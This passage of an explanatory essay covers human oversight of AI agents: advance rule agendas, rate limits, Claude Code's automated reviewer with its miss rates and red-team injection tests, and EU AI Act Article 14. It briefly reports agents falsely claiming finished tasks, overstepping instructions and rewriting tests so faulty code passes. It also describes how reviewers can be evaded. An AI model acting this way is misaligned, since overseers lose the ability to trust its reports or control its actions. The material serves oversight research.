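The full calendar is a near (or "proximal") reason, which bears on one action at one moment. The duty to students is a distant ("distal") reason, which bears on many actions over a long time. Baum and colleagues take this distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose example is a self-driving car that may brake and merge perfectly but still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A system "tracks" a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. The professor's agent isn't tracking her duty to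 students if it would decline the same meetings whether or not she supervised any.

A human assistant picks up distant reasons from training, colleagues and conversation. An agent has no reliable equivalent, so the professor has to write them down. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. Hers might include:

- **Purposes:** Keep the correspondence moving, and put supervision ahead of press requests when they conflict.
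- **Authorization boundaries:** The agent may decline meetings but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** Where no rule settles a case, give weight to her duty to students and the reputation of her research group.
- **Escalation triggers:** Ask her when unsure, and alert her if students account for more than a third of the week's declined requests.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the professor inspects the results and revises the agenda. She might answer a question from the agent during the day, read its records in the evening, look for patterns once a month, and rewrite the agenda when her job changes. Of the five supervisory functions, she does less monitoring, more planning and instructing beforehand, and more learning afterward. She can still intervene, but mostly in response to a trigger.

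Baum and colleagues identify four ways this can fail:

| Failure | What it might look like | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentions students | The professor |
| Translation | The software turns "give weight to students" into a rule that accepts every student's request | The software's provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the right rule but doesn't follow it | The provider |
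| Inspection | The records show the pattern, but nobody reads them | The professor, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

To "answer" for harm here means to owe an explanation for it, which is different from being to blame. Baum and colleagues argue that the professor owes an explanation even if her agenda was reasonable and nobody could have foreseen the harm, because she had the chance to take precautions. The provider may also owe one, and neither obligation reduces the other.

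The account is philosophical and includes no experiment. Related evidence is mixed. Written limits greatly reduced rule-breaking in the sales test described earlier, but summaries of long sessions often leave them out. Baum and colleagues also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who deliberately tried to make live agents fail. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, so a professor who inspected only the agent's reports would be misled.

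Baum and colleagues, the strongest advocates of anticipatory oversight, say it requires software that can represent the reasons behind rules, keep records a person can read, and apply revisions promptly. They think current systems probably fall short, and that people should postpone high-risk uses that depend on this oversight until the software improves.

Baum and colleagues also worry about an illusion of control. A written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a history of revisions look like control even if the agent would have behaved the same way without them. They say their requirements make this illusion easier to recognize but don't prevent it. Their definition of tracking suggests a practical test, changing a rule to see whether the agent's behavior changes. For example, after banning the agent from sending manuscripts, the professor could have a colleague ask it for one.

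A harder problem is that people can't write down reasons they haven't thought of. The professor would set a trigger about students only if she already suspected that they might lose out. Revising the agenda helps the following week, which is soon enough for a declined meeting but too late for a leaked manuscript. Broad triggers, such as "ask before doing anything you can't undo", cover more surprises, but somebody or something has to recognize when an action can't be undone.

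Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an organization's own rules can control what its agent can access but don't establish the legal authority under which it acts. The professor can allow her agent to accept invitations, but her permission doesn't determine whether accepting one commits her university to pay for the trip.

### Slowing the steps that matter

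People can also slow the agent down. A delay holds an action for a fixed time and then lets it run unless someone objects. A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind the agent may take in an hour. A mandatory stop holds an irreversible step until a person approves it.

Rate limits are useful because they reduce the damage from errors nobody predicted. If an agent deletes a file every ten seconds and its owner needs three hours to notice, the owner loses 1,080 files. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, the owner loses at most 60.

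Time-scale separation requires only that the changes a person has to judge happen slowly enough for that person to judge them. Slowing every action would waste the agent's speed. The shop's agent could keep running commands every ten seconds but change its overall plan at most once a day, giving the owner at least a day to understand each plan.

How much time an agent loses by stopping for approval depends on how fast people respond. Suppose it has to stop four times in each hour of work. If each answer takes a minute, the stops add about 7% to the time. If each takes half an hour, they add two hours. The agent could cut the two-hour loss to half an hour by saving the four steps for a single review, or to almost nothing if it had other useful work to do while it waited.

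Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users who replaced most permission prompts with Claude Code's automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a piece of software. At face value, this means that the prompts had been reducing their output by a fifth. But these users had chosen the automated check, and the most active programmers may have been the most likely to choose it.

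There is less evidence about the benefit of a delay for human review. Unlike the five-second halt in the futures market, such a delay helps only if the person uses the time. A permission prompt already forces a stop, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command at one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people choose between alternative courses of action at such a stop, instead of accepting or rejecting one.

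The main objection to slowing agents down is economic. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work on its own. A company that adds delays bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders its agent might have harmed. Companies will therefore probably add fewer delays than would be best for everyone.

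According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the European Commission's science and ethics advisers recommended in November 2026 that the pace of developing and deploying AI should depend on how dangerous it is. They also want stronger testing and oversight where a system is highly autonomous or its deployment is hard to reverse. Their recommendations are not binding.

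### Fast reviewers with a human policy

An automatic reviewer can keep up with the agent while people decide what it should block. Claude Code's auto mode, which is the automated check mentioned above, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts the agent's actions:

- Reading and searching files go ahead without review, since they change nothing.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can inspect and undo them later.
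- Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and handing work to subagents, goes to the reviewer, which is a separate AI model.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter that leans toward blocking either allows the action or sends it to a slower stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

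The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to allow an action. People set the reviewer's policy. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can edit the rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job from a similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation because the job might be someone else's.

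After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, the software ends the run. These limits trigger escalation even if the agent doesn't realize it is in trouble.

### Does the automatic reviewer do better than people?

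The automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work from May and June 2026. The sessions came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data, and its safety systems had flagged each one for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The severity scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a live database.

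At severity level 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level.

Flagged sessions are not a random sample, because something in each of them had already looked suspicious. The share of all auto-mode sessions that do serious harm is therefore presumably much lower than 2.4%. The comparison between the two modes could also mislead. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 do serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because long unattended runs contain more that looks odd, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer, although both modes did the same amount of harm. The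 error could also go the other way and hide part of a real advantage of auto mode.

Users had also chosen which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky jobs. The tester study is better evidence on this point because people and the automatic reviewer reviewed the same commands. The comparison of real sessions gives some reassurance that the reviewer still has an advantage outside a test.

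Anthropic also had outsiders attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic used some of these to improve the reviewer, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of the 720 attempts worked with auto mode on. This test is weaker evidence about the reviewer, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 worked on the latest Claude models with the reviewer off.

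### Who supervises the reviewer?

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and recommends that people check changes to critical systems themselves.

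The reviewer also never sees some important decisions, because edits to files in the project folder skip the review. For example, an agent can rewrite a test there so that faulty code passes. Auto mode therefore doesn't replace a ban on editing tests.

A second automatic reviewer could supervise the first, but then somebody would have to supervise the second. Adding levels helps only if each one makes fewer and slower decisions than the one below it, until a person can handle what remains. That person can supervise the reviewer without judging individual actions, by measuring how often it makes mistakes and adjusting its policy, much as the reactor's operator adjusts a set point.

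Reading a random sample of approved actions is a weak way to measure how often a reviewer misses dangerous ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Someone who reads 300 approved actions and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are dangerous. But if the reviewer approves 10,000 actions a day, those could still include nearly 100 dangerous ones. Planting known dangerous actions works better. If a tester submits 300 of them in an environment where they can't do damage, and the reviewer approves 30, the tester can reasonably estimate a 10% miss rate after one afternoon.

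The planted actions have to resemble real ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, about a third of its miss rate on the real cases. Part of the gap may come from a difference in the type of danger, since the real cases involved agents that were trying too hard to help.

The tester should also be independent of the company that built the reviewer. If one company makes the agent, the reviewer and the model that grades the results, all three may overlook the same things. Apollo Research kept one set of attacks secret from Anthropic and used it to check the improved reviewer. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that an attacker who takes over the component that enforces the rules could make it approve prohibited actions.

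### Helping people stay engaged

Some decisions still go to a person, and they tend to be the difficult ones. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of the people who supervise agents as seriously as the agents' abilities. Besides breaks, planted errors and regular practice without AI, they propose several changes to the work itself:

- **Reviewing in batches.** The agent finishes a meaningful piece of work and shows all the changes together. A programmer who sees a bug fix next to a rewritten test has a better chance of noticing that the test no longer checks for the bug.
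- **Asking a question before approval.** At a high-stakes moment, the software might ask what assumption the approval depends on.
- **Watching for signs of inattention.** If someone spends no longer on a 500-line change than on a ten-line one, that person may have stopped reading.
- **Changing the reviewer's incentives.** The person who approves the work shouldn't be someone who benefits from its approval, and employers should drop output targets that discourage careful reading.

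Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation and decision aids, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on people supervising agents. The evidence that attention declines is stronger than the evidence that these measures would restore it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early signs that people dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine, and many Claude Code users have turned their prompts off. Detailed explanations from the agent may not help much, because readers can become too attached to the first account they see.

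The most serious difficulty is volume, because no redesign of the screen will let an engineer read everything the agents write. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating expert attention as scarce, with machines checking whatever doesn't need judgment and people handling the rest. Their measures therefore depend on written limits and automatic reviewers to shorten the queue for human review first. Anticipatory oversight in turn depends on engaged people, since a professor with no time to inspect the agent's records will never find out what her agenda left out.

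Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. That answer is enough for now, given how often current agents still overstep. They add that training on tired people's approvals could make agents harder to supervise. This argument is persuasive about approval-based training but doesn't rule out other methods.

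### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight of some AI systems is also a legal requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

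- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behavior;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping an agent takes some planning. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, so the designer has to decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop.

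The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (Even this has exceptions for police and border authorities.)

Article 14 also gives no figure for time, such as the nuclear regulators' 30 minutes, and doesn't explicitly require a provider to compare how fast harm can occur with how fast a person can respond. A stop button on a system that does its damage in five seconds would formally satisfy the last item on the list, and a regulator would have to rely on the word "effectively" to object.

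Many agents will fall outside the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The classification depends mainly on whether the system is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The shop's cost-cutting agent probably isn't high-risk, while an agent that grades school exams probably is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only this classification, and guidance on meeting the requirements is still to come.

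The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. Gardhouse and colleagues say that late technical standards were a key reason for the delay.

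### Could rules written in advance be enough?

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. Readable records would help people monitor the agent, and escalation triggers would help them intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) add that an overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision, and that rubber-stamping every output isn't meaningful oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every action to a person would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

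Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful that agents can meet the requirements at all. They think Article 14 assumes that people can understand an agent's behavior as it happens and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it, and reversing actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring oversight of agents suited to each situation, and finds that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents can provide it.

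Article 14 seems to rule out relying on advance rules alone, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use and to stop it. Advance rules combined with live monitoring, escalation triggers and a working way to stop the agent could plausibly be enough if the agent's harms develop slowly or people can reverse them. If the harm is fast and permanent, the rules would have to prevent the action altogether. Regulators will have to decide case by case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

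It is also unclear who would have to write the rules. Article 14 places its duties on the provider, but the deployer, the organization that uses the agent, usually knows much more about the distant reasons. Baum and colleagues think the task could fall under Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight and to follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues think the article requires deployers to monitor the system and suspend it if a serious risk appears, but doesn't clearly require them to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. On that reading, a school could buy an exam-grading agent with well-designed escalation triggers and never turn them on.
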